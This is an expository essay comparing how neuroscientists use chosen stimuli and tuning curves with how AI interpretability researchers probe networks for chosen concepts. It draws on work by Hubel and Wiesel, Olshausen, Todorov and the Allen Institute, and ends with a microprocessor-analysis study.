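# Chosen stimuli in neuroscience and chosen concepts in AI interpretability

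## Tuning curves, probes and the streetlight effect

Brains and artificial neural networks are both made of very large numbers of simple connected parts, and researchers study these parts in similar ways. Sensory neuroscientists present pictures, sounds or other stimuli to an animal or a person and record how neurons respond. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of AI systems, feed inputs to a trained network and record the numbers it computes along the way. In both fields, researchers often pick a property first, such as the tilt of a line or the language of a sentence, and then look for the part that responds to it.

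This method has produced some of the best-known findings in neuroscience. But it can find only the properties that researchers list in advance, and a part that responds to one of them may have a different role. When neuroscientists applied their field's standard analyses to a microprocessor, a chip that engineers understand completely, they got plausible but misleading accounts of its parts.

### What an experimenter measures in a neuron

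A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An experimenter can record the spikes of a single cell by placing the tip of a very fine wire beside it, and usually summarises them as a firing rate, the number of spikes per second. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, recorded this way from 24 anaesthetised cats. The striate cortex, also called primary visual cortex or V1, is the first part of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Hubel and Wiesel recorded several hundred cells but based their account on 45, each of which they watched for two to nine hours. The cells fired at up to about ten spikes a second even when the light did not change, so a "response" meant a change from that background rate.

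Hubel and Wiesel began by mapping a cell's receptive field, the patch of retina where light altered the cell's firing. They shone a small spot at one place after another and marked whether firing rose or fell. Hartline had introduced the term "receptive field" in 1938 for cells in the retina; neuroscientists now use it for the part or pattern of the input that changes a neuron's response. One cell had a narrow upright strip where light raised its firing, between two regions where light suppressed it. A bright upright slit along the strip made the cell fire strongly. The cell did not respond to a horizontal slit, which covered only a little of the strip and more of the suppressing regions.

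Turning the slit through a range of angles and plotting the result gives a tuning curve, which is a neuron's average response plotted against one stimulus property. The experimenter chooses the property, say orientation, and shows a bar or a grating (a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes) at a series of angles. The same stimulus does not produce the same number of spikes every time, so the experimenter repeats each angle and takes the mean:

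f(θ) = E[r | θ]

Here θ is the angle, r is the response, and E[r | θ] is the average response at that angle. For orientation, the curve is typically bell-shaped and peaks at the cell's "preferred" angle. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare a tuned neuron to a radio set to one station.

Which stimulus a neuron encodes best can depend on how noisy its responses are, so an experimenter with an accurate tuning curve can still be wrong to take its peak as what the neuron stands for. In *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, Butts and Goldman (2006) calculated how much the responses of a neuron with a bell-shaped tuning curve reveal about each stimulus. With little noise, the best-encoded stimuli lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak, near the steepest part of the curve, where a small change in the stimulus makes a large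 change in firing. With four times as much noise, the best-encoded stimulus was the one at the peak.

A tuning curve also plots a neuron's response against only one variable, which the experimenter chose. *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability* lists other factors that change the response, including the contrast of the stimulus, the animal's movements and the state of its brain.

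Hubel and Wiesel did not originally plan to test orientation. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalled that they spent about a month showing cortical cells the spots and rings that had worked in the retina, with almost no success. Several hours into one recording, a cell began to fire rapidly as they slid a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and only within a narrow range of angles.

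### What a researcher measures in a network

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. In the simplest designs, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function and passes on the result, which is its activation. For a given input, a layer's activations form a list of numbers, h. The weights are set by training, and nobody specifies what role each unit will have.

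A concept, in this field, is a property with a human name that a researcher looks for in the network, such as "striped" or "French text". A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from the activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the procedure. The researcher labels a collection of inputs according to whether the concept is present, runs them through the network, records h for each, and trains the probe to predict the label from h. The most common kind is linear:

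p = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in the list w, adds up the products and a constant b, and uses the function σ to convert the total into a number p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b, but not the network, until p is near 1 for the French texts and near 0 for the others. The researcher then scores the probe on texts that were not used to train it.

If the probe succeeds, w picks out a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call a unit or direction a feature when they propose that it is a meaningful part of what the network represents. The concept comes from the researcher's own vocabulary, so calling the direction a feature makes a further claim about the network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) counts the choice of properties to probe for among the method's assumptions.

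Language researchers were training such classifiers by 2015, and *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the "linear classifier probe" as a general tool. Its experiments showed that classes became easier to separate with each deeper layer. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), as researchers tested whether they could recover properties such as sentence length and grammatical category from a layer's activations.

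Side by side, the two procedures look like this:

| Step | Neuron | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a property | The orientation of a line | Whether a text is in French |
| Present examples that vary it | Bars or gratings at many angles | Texts with the labels "French" and "not French" |
| Find what responds | A cell whose firing rate changes with the angle | A unit or direction whose activation differs between the labels |
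| Draw the conclusion | "This cell represents orientation" | "This direction represents French" |

Tuning curves and probes are similar but work in opposite directions. A tuning curve shows how a response depends on the stimulus, which neuroscientists call encoding, while a probe predicts a property from the response, which they call decoding. Hubel and Wiesel also started with a cell and looked for the property it responded to, whereas researchers using a probe start with a property and look for where the network represents it. Neuroscientists sometimes start with a property too, as when they search for a brain region that responds to faces. In every case the researcher supplies both the property and the examples, which are called a stimulus set in neuroscience and, when labelled for use with a probe, a probe dataset.

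### Looking where the light is

In an old joke, a policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight, and eventually asks whether the man is sure he lost them there. The man says no, he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. The streetlight effect, named after this joke, is the tendency to search where looking is easy and so find only what is there.

Bars and gratings are easy to produce, and a single number describes the angle of each. Similarly, a concept is easy to probe for when somebody has already collected labelled examples of it. Sharkey and colleagues argue that researchers can probe a network only for concepts they have defined well enough to build a good dataset, and so find only those "that we were already looking for". They use the phrase "Streetlight Interpretability" for a related habit among researchers who trace how a network carries out a task.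 These researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, which makes the work look easier than it is, and attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well.

Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, raised the same doubt about the human brain in *These neurons have food on the brain* (MIT News, 2022). More than twenty years earlier, Kanwisher had discovered regions of the visual cortex that respond selectively to faces, and researchers had since found others for places, bodies and words, mostly by setting out to look for them. Kanwisher worried that there might be other things nobody had thought to look for. Kanwisher also asked how we know that a selectivity already found belongs to the basic structure of the visual pathway and is "not something we found just because we were looking for it."

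The joke illustrates only the first of these worries. The man looking under the streetlight knows he hasn't found his keys. An experimenter who finds a cell that responds to faces has a real result, but can't tell from that result alone whether faces are only a small part of what the cell responds to.

### Three claims inside "represents"

Much of the trouble comes from the word "represents", which covers at least three claims: that the system responds to X, that it mainly encodes X, and that it uses X. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give measures that help distinguish these claims. Let s be the property and r the response. H(s) and H(r) measure how much each varies, in bits, and I(s;r), the information they share, is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

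**The system responds to X.** Pohl and colleagues call this sensitivity and measure it as I(s;r) / H(s), the share of the property's variability that one can recover from the response. A tuning curve that is not flat and a probe that beats chance on new inputs are both evidence for it. This claim is weak. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. They add that a V1 cell of the kind Hubel and Wiesel described could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a patch of texture, since its firing correlates with all of them.

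**X is what it mainly encodes.** The relevant measure is specificity, I(s;r) / H(r), the share of the variability in the response that the property explains. Sensitivity and specificity can differ. Suppose a unit has four equally common levels of activation. The two higher levels occur only with French texts and the two lower ones only with other texts, and within each pair the level depends on whether the text is formal. Then H(s) is 1 bit, H(r) is 2 bits and I(s;r) is 1 bit. Sensitivity is 1, so a probe for French scores perfectly. Specificity is only one half, because the rest of the variation depends on formality, which the probe's score does not measure.

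A property that the researcher left out can mislead even more. Pohl and colleagues imagine a search for the brain's representation of ripeness that uses a variety of apple in which red apples tend to be ripe and green ones unripe. A response to colour would then look like a response to ripeness. Using apples that can stay green when ripe would solve this, but an experimenter will only think to do so if they have already considered colour as an alternative explanation.

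A system can contain information that it does not use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many visual areas, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. Changing the response and observing the effect gives stronger evidence of use. In a 1990 experiment that Pohl and colleagues describe, Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated monkeys' neurons that preferred one direction of motion, and the animals' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. A probe does not intervene on anything, so Sharkey and colleagues would use one only to generate hypotheses about what a network uses.

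Kanwisher's doubt about the known regions concerns the middle claim. Nobody disputes that the face regions respond to faces, but it was an open question how prominent faces are among all the things the visual pathway encodes. An experiment that compares faces with a few other categories cannot answer that question.

### Naming the property first, or last

Researchers found the face regions through hypothesis-driven work, in which the experimenter names a property before collecting the data and then tests for it. In data-driven work, an algorithm looks for structure in the responses, and the researcher then tries to name it. Kanwisher and Meenakshi Khosla, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, applied the data-driven method to brain scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs. They recovered the four known selectivities and, to their surprise, found a fifth, for food.

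Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction in interpretability. In concept-based work, researchers start with a role, such as detecting French, and look for the component that fills it. In what Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering, researchers first break the network into components, often with an algorithm that receives no labels, and then try to work out the role of each one.

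The MIT approach depended on human choices and built-in assumptions, so Khosla's description of it as "hypothesis-free" is too generous. Somebody chose the photographs. The scanner measured voxels, small volumes of brain that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the algorithm that separated the signals within them relied on assumptions about what counts as a separate signal. A person then had to look at the results and decide that "food" was the right name for what pizza and apples had in common. Hypothesis-driven work also has an advantage over this approach. An experimenter who suspects that a response depends on colour can vary colour independently of ripeness, while a collection of ordinary photographs may never separate the two. Pohl and colleagues point out more generally that measures of sensitivity and specificity always depend on the experimental setup.

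Data-driven methods therefore move the choices to a different place, and researchers have to find out case by case whether this leaves them better off. Neuroscientists have had decades to do so. Hu and colleagues think that interpretability has been following a similar path, from striking single units to doubts about how much those units explain. But some of the old difficulties may not carry over from brains to networks, because a researcher can read every activation in a network and rerun it at will. What, then, can someone who searches a network for named concepts learn from neuroscience?

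## How a chosen set of stimuli shapes what neurons seem to encode

Every measurement behind a tuning curve can be correct, and the curve can still give the wrong idea of a cell. Two made-up cells are enough to show this. Suppose both respond to two properties of an image, a and b, which might be how sharply an outline curves and how coarse a surface looks. The first cell's firing rate, in spikes per second, is

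r = 20 · max(0, 0.6a + 0.8b)

This cell adds up the two properties, with slightly more weight on b, and max(0, …) keeps the rate from falling below zero.

### Varying one property and fixing the rest

Researchers studying outlines in one laboratory hold b at 0, raise a to 1, record 12 spikes per second and report that the cell is tuned to a. Researchers studying surfaces in a second laboratory hold a at 0, raise b to 1, record 16 spikes per second and report that the cell is tuned to b. Both reports are true, but neither laboratory has found the stimulus that drives the cell hardest. A fair comparison requires every stimulus to have the same overall strength, so that a² + b² = 1. The cell then responds most when a and b are in the same proportion as their weights, at (0.6, 0.8), where it fires at 20 · (0.36 + 0.64) = 20 spikes per second.

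The second cell multiplies the two properties:

r = 20 · max(0, a) · max(0, b)

| Stimulus (a, b) | Cell that adds | Cell that multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 12 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 16 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 20 | 9.6 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 19.8 | 10 |

If the two laboratories compare notes on the first cell and assume that it adds the effects of a and b, they can work out the whole rule from their two numbers. Both recorded silence from the second cell, so they have nothing to compare. The first laboratory would conclude that a is irrelevant and probably move on to another cell. If its researchers had happened to hold b at 1, they would have found that a raises the rate from 0 to 20.

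In the mid-2000s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field made the general version of this point in a critique of research on V1. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a 2004 presentation of their argument, Olshausen noted that neurons are highly nonlinear and that no general method exists for characterising a nonlinear system. If a cell just added its inputs, an experimenter could measure its response to each point of the image separately and predict its response to any picture. When inputs interact, the experimenter may have to test combinations, and there are far too many to test them all. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey can form 2³⁸⁴ different pictures, more than 10¹⁰⁰.

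Experimenters therefore test a tiny fraction of the possible stimuli, and for decades most of those who studied V1 chose bars, spots and gratings. Showing a single bar on a blank screen can't reveal how a cell's response to that bar changes when other bars surround it. In a 1992 experiment that Olshausen cites, Knierim and Van Essen put a short bar inside a cell's receptive field and a texture of other bars outside it. The surrounding bars usually did little when they appeared alone, but they reduced the response to the central bar by 34% on average across 122 cells. In 41% of the cells the reduction also depended on the angle of the surrounding bars, and most of those cells fired more when the central bar was at a different angle from the rest.

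The spots that Hubel and Wiesel first tried on cortical cells were a more extreme case, because a spot has no orientation, and orientation turned out to be the property that mattered.

An orientation tuning curve is still a true description of how a cell responds to bars on a plain background. The curve alone doesn't show whether the tuning holds when other things vary, but for orientation in V1 it seems that it largely does. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 438 macaque V1 neurons with a digital twin, a deep network that researchers fit to recorded neurons so that they can test stimuli in simulation. They ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and selected the 15 with the highest and the 15 with the lowest predicted response for each neuron. A language model then wrote a short description of what each group had in common. Nobody had chosen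 the photographs for their lines, but the V1 descriptions still featured oriented edges and the fineness of patterns, the properties that experimenters had been measuring with gratings.

However, the monkeys in the V1 recordings saw only greyscale images, so the twin could not learn how those cells respond to colour.

Research on area V4, a later stage of the visual pathway, is more like the example of the two laboratories. Pasupathy and Connor reported in 2001 that V4 cells respond selectively to an outline's curvature, and other researchers have described cells in the higher visual areas as selective for texture. Lad and colleagues observe that such findings came one at a time, from "curated stimulus sets designed to test specific hypotheses". Testing a cell with plain silhouettes can show that it responds to curvature, but not whether it also needs a particular colour or surface.

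When Lad and colleagues applied their method to 205 V4 neurons, this time with colour images, the descriptions tended to combine form, colour and texture. To check a description, they used an image generator to make pictures from it and ran those through the twin. For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, these pictures produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images. Randomly drawn photographs did so for about 10%.

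This is good evidence that the earlier reports each identified one part of a combination, but the responses in the check are the twin's predictions, not new recordings. The language model's descriptions may also miss properties that have no convenient name. Lad and colleagues found a possible sign of this in V1, where pictures made from descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for only 56% of cells, compared with 97.6% in V4. They suggest that some of what suppresses a V1 cell may be too fine-grained to put into words.

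### Choosing the cells and naming the winner

To find a cell to measure, experimenters traditionally lowered an electrode into the cortex while showing the animal a search stimulus, such as a moving bar, and stopped when a cell responded. Suppose 30 of every 100 cells respond to bars. An experimenter who searches with bars will study only those 30 and find that every cell in the sample responds to bars. Even accurate tuning curves for these cells contain no information about the other 70.

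Biased sampling is the first of five problems Olshausen identified with the standard view of V1. Electrodes pick up cells with large spikes more easily than cells with small ones, and experimenters favour cells that respond to visual stimuli and fire often. Olshausen estimated that experiments missed 5 to 10% of cells because their spikes were small, another 5 to 10% because they seemed unresponsive, and 50 to 60% because their firing rates were low.

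That last figure is less surprising than it looks. Suppose that the average firing rates of cells follow an exponential distribution, with many quiet cells and a few busy ones, and that the overall mean is 4 spikes per second. This is one of the cases Olshausen plots. The share of cells that fire faster than some threshold t is then

e^(−t/4)

An experimenter who overlooks every cell below 3 spikes per second will miss 53% of the population. The remaining cells will average 7 spikes per second, so the experimenter will also overestimate how active the cortex is. Olshausen could point to reports of rarely firing cells in insects, songbirds, rabbits and people.

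The second problem is the choice of simple stimuli. The third, Olshausen argued, is that researchers are under pressure to tell a story, so they show where a theory fits the data and seldom where it fails. For example, V1 cells are divided into "simple" cells, in which light and dark excite separate regions of the receptive field, and "complex" cells, in which those regions overlap. Olshausen asked whether these categories are real or come from stimulating the cells with bars. Skottun and colleagues had reported in 1991 that a measure based on drifting gratings sorted nearly all cells the same way as the conventional tests. This gives the categories some support, but gratings and bars are similar enough that the two methods could share a bias.

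The fourth problem is that experimenters study cells one at a time, although the cells depend heavily on one another. According to figures Olshausen cites, less than 5% of the excitatory input to the middle layer of V1 comes from the relay that carries signals from the eyes. Much of the rest must come from other cortical cells.

The fifth, which Olshausen calls "ecological deviance", is that models built from simple stimuli do badly on natural scenes. Olshausen and colleagues mapped the receptive fields of V1 cells in anaesthetised cats with a flickering artificial pattern, then used the maps to predict how the cells would respond to film clips. For most cells the correlation between prediction and response was well below 0.5, so the map explained less than a quarter of the variance. Another group had explained 20 to 30%.

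The "85%" in the title comes from multiplying two rough numbers. Allowing for overlap among the missing groups, Olshausen put the share of cells that researchers had adequately sampled at 40%, and called this generous. For those cells, the standard model might explain 30 to 40% of the variance in their responses:

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

So researchers understood somewhere between 12 and 16% of what V1 does, and about 85% remained.

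The figure is better as a provocation than as a measurement. It assumes that nothing is known about the unsampled cells, though some may well behave like their neighbours, and it equates explained variance with understanding. Better stimuli could not account for all of the variation in a cell's response, because some of it is unrelated to the stimulus. One study that Olshausen cites attributed as much as 80% of the variation to the ongoing activity of surrounding cells. Still, the two factors in the calculation correspond to two mistakes that a researcher can make independently. For example, even a perfect model of the sampled cells would have left out 60% of the population.

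Olshausen's remedies were to use natural scenes as stimuli and to record from many cells at once. Rust and Movshon, however, defended artificial stimuli. The Allen Institute for Brain Science later took up the second remedy on a large scale because, as *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* explains, much of the foundational work on vision used stimuli that experimenters had tuned by hand to suit each neuron, usually in one brain area at a time. The institute's researchers instead used a standard procedure to image cells in awake mice, with a protein that lights up as calcium enters an active cell. They eventually covered more than 63,000 neurons in six areas of the visual cortex.

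Saskia de Vries and colleagues analysed nearly 60,000 of these neurons. The mice had watched simple images, photographs and short films, including the opening shot of *Touch of Evil*. Fewer than 10% of the neurons behaved as the textbook model predicts, according to the institute's announcement, reproduced by Technology Networks as *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work The Way We Thought*. About two-thirds of the others responded reliably to some of the stimuli, but in a more specialised way than the model allows. The remaining third, roughly 30% of all the neurons, were active but did not respond reliably to any of the stimuli.

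The survey's "fewer than 10%" is a share of cells, while Olshausen's 12 to 16% is a share of cells multiplied by a share of variance, so the first figure does not confirm the second. The figures also come from different animals. The classic model is based on cats and primates, whose vision is sharpest at the centre of gaze in a way that mouse vision is not, and the Allen researchers acknowledge that mice may see differently.

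The unreliable third is the hardest group to interpret. Those cells might respond to some visual pattern that was not in the set, like the multiplying cell when b is 0. Or they might have little to do with vision. Other groups had found that running drives activity in the visual cortex, but whether the mice were running explained only a small part of the variability. The imaging method could also have missed weak responses, because it tracks calcium rather than the spikes themselves. Showing every cell the same stimuli gives a fairer count, but an experimenter who adjusts the stimulus for each cell, as in the older approach, is more likely to find what drives it. The survey was also selective about cells, because the researchers could image only the types that their genetically modified mice had been bred to label.

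De Vries said the previous studies were not "all a big mistake," but that the cells they described had turned out to be a very small fraction of the cortex. Hubel and Wiesel's method was suited to finding cells with clear preferences, but it could not show how common those cells were.

Selection also happens after the recording, when an experimenter compares the responses and names the cell after the stimulus that produced the highest one. Some stimulus will rank highest even if the cell has no preference. For example, if a cell responds equally to 20 objects, at 10 spikes per second, and the measurements scatter around this value with a standard deviation of 3, the highest of the 20 measurements will on average be about 15.6. The experimenter may then think that the cell prefers that object. Repeating the measurement on fresh trials will expose this mistake, but it will not show whether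 a cell that really does respond best to one of the 20 objects would respond far more to something nobody showed it.

Around 1970, Charles Gross and colleagues described a cell in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex that responded best to the shape of a monkey's hand. This area is the last of the mainly visual areas in the monkey brain. They found the cell's preference when someone waved a hand in front of the screen after their usual stimuli had failed. Gross and others later reported cells that responded to faces. Tests with only bars and gratings would not have found these cells, so the discovery supports showing animals a wide range of stimuli. It also shows how much the description of the first cell depended on what happened to be in the room.

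Keiji Tanaka developed a more systematic approach called the reduction method. The experimenter records a cell's responses to many objects, picks the object that produces the strongest response, and simplifies its image step by step. A water bottle might become a plain outline and then an ellipse. The experimenter stops when any further change weakens the response, and calls what remains the cell's "critical feature".

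The reduction method can reveal that a cell needs two properties together, which varying one property from a blank starting point did not. Suppose the best object for the multiplying cell has a and b both equal to 1. The cell fires at 20, and removing either property takes it to zero, so the experimenter discovers that it needs both. But the method only removes things, so it cannot find a stronger stimulus that contains something none of the original objects had. A different starting object or order of simplification could also lead to a different feature. Later researchers searched with algorithms that generate new images in response to a cell's firing.

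Some of the labels from this period have held up. Khosla and Kanwisher's data-driven analysis found selectivity for faces, among other selectivities, in human brain data. This suggests that face selectivity is more than a product of the stimuli experimenters chose, though human data can't show that any particular monkey cell is correctly labeled a "face cell".

### Variables that change together

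A larger set of stimuli will not help if two properties always vary together in it, as redness and ripeness do in Pohl and colleagues' example of the apples. This problem is severe for neuroscientists who study the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement through signals sent down the spinal cord. They choose a task instead of a picture. They train a monkey to move or push something, then look for features of the movement that vary with the firing of cells.

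In the 1960s Edward Evarts had monkeys make movements at a single joint and found that the firing of many cells followed the force the animal exerted. Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues introduced a different task in the early 1980s. The monkey moved its hand from a central point to one of several targets arranged in a circle, and a cell's firing rate varied with the direction of the reach:

r = c + g · cos(θ − θₚ)

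Here θ is the movement direction, θₚ is the cell's preferred direction, c is its average firing rate and g is the strength of its tuning. Moran and Schwartz, in *Motor cortical representation of speed and direction during reaching* (1999), used eight targets and found that firing also followed the speed of the hand from moment to moment. They fitted a single equation to both direction and speed.

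Others reported cells related to hand position and acceleration, target location and distance, joint configuration, and the order of movements in a sequence. In 1978, W. T. Thach had already looked for cells related to muscle activity, joint position and the direction of the next intended movement, and found all three types in nearly equal numbers. This result would be less surprising if the variables rise and fall together, so that a cell related to one seems related to the rest, than if each label describes what a cell is for.

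Position, velocity, acceleration and force vary together because physics links them. Velocity is the rate at which position changes, acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and force produces acceleration. An experimenter can separate colour from ripeness by picking apples that are green when ripe, but can't ask a monkey to move its hand without changing the hand's position. Fetz (2009), in *Are movement parameters recognizably coded in the activity of single neurons?*, a paper dating from 1992, was sceptical. On this view, single cells don't have to encode such variables in any recognisable form, because movement depends on the combined effect of all the cells that project to the spinal cord.

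Emanuel Todorov, then at University College London, offered a more specific explanation in 2000. Suppose that motor cortex cells do nothing more than activate muscles. A muscle pulls less strongly when it is already short, and less strongly again while it is shortening quickly. To produce the same force, the brain has to send it more activation in both cases, and the extra amount depends on the position and velocity of the hand. In simplified form, for cells that drive the muscles pulling in the direction of movement, the model is

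r = C + ½(f + m · acceleration + k · position) + b · velocity

C is a baseline and f is the force the hand exerts on an outside object. The constants m, k and b are the arm's mass, stiffness and damping, which Todorov set to 1, 50 and 10 in standard units. The neurons fire about a tenth of a second before the movement.

When a monkey pushes against a fixed handle, only f changes, and the cell looks like a force cell. In a typical reach of 15 centimetres, the hand's speed might peak at 0.42 metres per second and its acceleration at 1.85 metres per second squared. The acceleration term then contributes at most 0.9, the position term 3.75 and the velocity term 4.2, so the cell looks like a velocity cell. If the monkey makes the same reach at half the speed, the velocity term peaks at 2.1 while the position term still reaches 3.75, and the experimenter would call it a position cell, although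 the cell has not changed.

Todorov also tested a standard way of labelling cells. James Ashe and Georgopoulos had recorded 290 motor cortex cells during reaching and labelled each cell with whichever of four variables, taken alone, best predicted its firing. Todorov applied the same method to 290 simulated cells whose firing reflected random mixtures of position, velocity and acceleration, with no separate signal for target direction.

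| Label | Recorded cells | Simulated cells | Largest term actually in the simulated cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target direction | 47% | 43% | 0% |
| Velocity | 40% | 39% | 49% |
| Position | 7% | 16% | 46% |
| Acceleration | 7% | 2% | 5% |

The procedure found direction cells in a population that had none. In each trial, the direction of the target stays the same while the other three variables change, and a mixture of those three can resemble a constant more than it resembles any one of them. The procedure had to give each cell one of four labels, and none of them was "mixture", so it assigned "target direction" to cells that did not fit the other three labels well.

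Georgopoulos and Ashe replied that their result did not depend on how they had processed the data. Todorov had shown that smoothing the spike counts and taking their square root inflated the number of direction cells in the simulation. When Georgopoulos and Ashe dropped the square root, 43% of their recorded cells were still classified as direction cells, and leaving out the smoothing as well made little difference. Todorov answered that a biased procedure can give the same wrong answer with or without these steps. The simulation contained no direction cells, yet 26% of its cells were classified as such even when the raw spike counts were used. This seems a fair reply about the procedure, but it doesn't settle what the real cells do. The simulation shows that the percentages are what one would expect if direction cells did not exist, but they may be equally compatible with the existence of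 such cells.

Moran and Schwartz objected to Todorov's muscle model. They pointed out that real muscles exert almost no force when inactive, whereas the muscles in his equations always act as springs, so a relaxed arm would float at chest height. Their immediate concern was a finding from monkeys that drew spirals, in which the cortical signal ran further ahead of the hand on tight curves than on gentle ones. Schwartz had taken this as a clue to how the cortex controls curved movements, while Todorov had explained it as a side effect of mistaking a mixed signal for pure velocity. Todorov repeated the calculation using a much more detailed muscle model with 19 experimentally derived parameters and got a similar result. His explanation therefore remained possible, although the objection was right about the physiology.

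Stephen Scott, commenting on the exchange, traced the disagreement to the tasks. Researchers who followed Evarts studied single joints and found cells related to joints and muscles, while those who followed Georgopoulos studied whole-arm reaches and found cells related to the hand. Scott thought Todorov had shown that another reading was possible but had not disproved the original one. Fifteen years later, Georgopoulos and Carpenter (2015) still defended the reaching task in *Coding of movement in the motor cortex*. They called it a "conceptual leap" to relate the motor cortex to movements of the hand through space when others looked only at joints and muscles, and complained that people had forgotten this. They have a point, because single-joint experiments could not have revealed a relation to the direction of a reach, whatever its cause.

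Researchers can address this by using tasks that separate the variables, as far as physics permits. Scott and John Kalaska had monkeys make similar hand movements with the arm in different postures. The cells' activity changed with posture, which it should not have done if they encoded only the path of the hand. The results were more mixed in a similar experiment on the wrist, where some cells followed the muscles and others kept the same preferred direction in space as the posture changed. Most of the latter still changed their overall firing rate with posture, and Todorov showed that this could be enough for a group of them to drive a muscle correctly. Correlation alone is weak evidence of what a part is for, since even the transistors of a microprocessor have tuning curves.

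A task can also determine whether a variable matters to the animal. The hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex are famous for cells that seem to map space. Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017), in *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit*, mention cells related to an animal's location, head direction, speed and distance from a boundary. Much of this evidence comes from animals exploring an enclosure, where location is the variable that changes and that researchers track. But damage to the hippocampus also impairs some memory that has little to do with space, which suggested that location might be one case of something more general.

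Aronov and colleagues tested this idea by giving rats a task that varied sound. The rats used a joystick to move through a range of frequencies, as the Simons Foundation's *Mapping Beyond Space* describes. Certain cells fired at particular frequencies, as a place cell fires at a particular location. These cells overlapped with known spatial cell types. Other cells fired at other stages, from the lever press to the reward, so together the cells covered the whole task.

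The experiment shows that the circuit that maps location can also map sound frequency when an animal has to control it. In a Princeton University announcement, Aronov went further and described the cells as "general purpose neurons" that can represent any relevant information. One extra variable doesn't establish that, and the cells' activity at other stages of the task could reflect time or progress towards the reward as easily as what the rat was doing. The older maps of location remain accurate for a rat in an enclosure, but recordings made only in enclosures could not have shown that the circuit could also map sound.

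## Neuroscience methods tried on a microprocessor

Todorov knew what his simulated cells encoded because he had built them. Nobody knows a real brain that well. Eric Jonas, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Konrad Kording, then at Northwestern University, wanted a real device that people already understood and that was complicated enough to be a fair test, so they chose the microprocessor of an early games console. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they ran standard neuroscience analyses on the chip and compared the results with what engineers know about it.

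In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the problem they wanted to escape as circular. Neuroscientists can't tell whether their algorithms will be useful until they have the data, or whether the data will be useful until they have tested the algorithms.

### A radio that biologists could not fix

The inspiration was *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), an essay by Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who studied how cells kill themselves. Researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject, but the process seemed to be getting harder to understand. Lazebnik took his old mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. The essay imagines biologists trying to repair a transistor radio with about a hundred components.

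They would begin by buying many identical working radios and sorting the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot at the radios with metal particles, and note which damage stopped the music. Someone would discover that the radio needs a long extendable object, evidently the aerial, and name it the "Most Important Component". A student in another laboratory would find that some radios need a graphite object instead. The two camps would argue until somebody noticed a switch that determines which object the radio uses. Removing a part would have shown only whether the radio needed it with the switch in its current position.

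With a full catalogue of parts, the biologists could replace one that was visibly burnt. They could not repair a radio whose parts were out of tune, because tuning cannot be seen from a part's appearance or connections. Lazebnik thought a trained repairman would succeed because engineers have a standard, quantitative language for circuits, which biologists lack.

This thought experiment showed how such methods could fail, but it didn't test whether they do. Jonas and Kording ran a real experiment on a microprocessor, which is much more complicated than a radio.

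### The chip and its three behaviours

The MOS 6502 went on sale in 1975 and powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Atari Video Computer System used a nearly identical version. A group called Visual6502 dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out from the images how the transistors connect. A transistor in this chip is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage on one of them controls whether current can flow between the other two. The group identified 3,510 transistors that switch like this. They also inferred 1,018 simpler transistors that hold up the voltage on a wire, but the later analyses did not count these.

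A computer can use this wiring diagram to simulate the chip exactly. Jonas and Kording's simulation gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They could also change any part and run the simulation again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

They used three video games as behaviours: *Space Invaders* (1978), *Donkey Kong* (1981) and *Pitfall* (1981). They also tried *Asteroids*, but kept only the three games that reliably produced a picture. They simulated ten seconds of each, which came to more than 250 frames. The chip started each game and ran it without player input, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play and the hardware that reads the joystick had not yet been reconstructed.

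Jonas and Kording also described what a satisfying explanation of the processor would contain. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder converts it into signals that turn other parts of the chip on or off. Small stores called registers hold one byte each. If the instruction is to add two bytes, the arithmetic logic unit adds them and the result goes to a register or back to memory. Then the processor fetches the next instruction.

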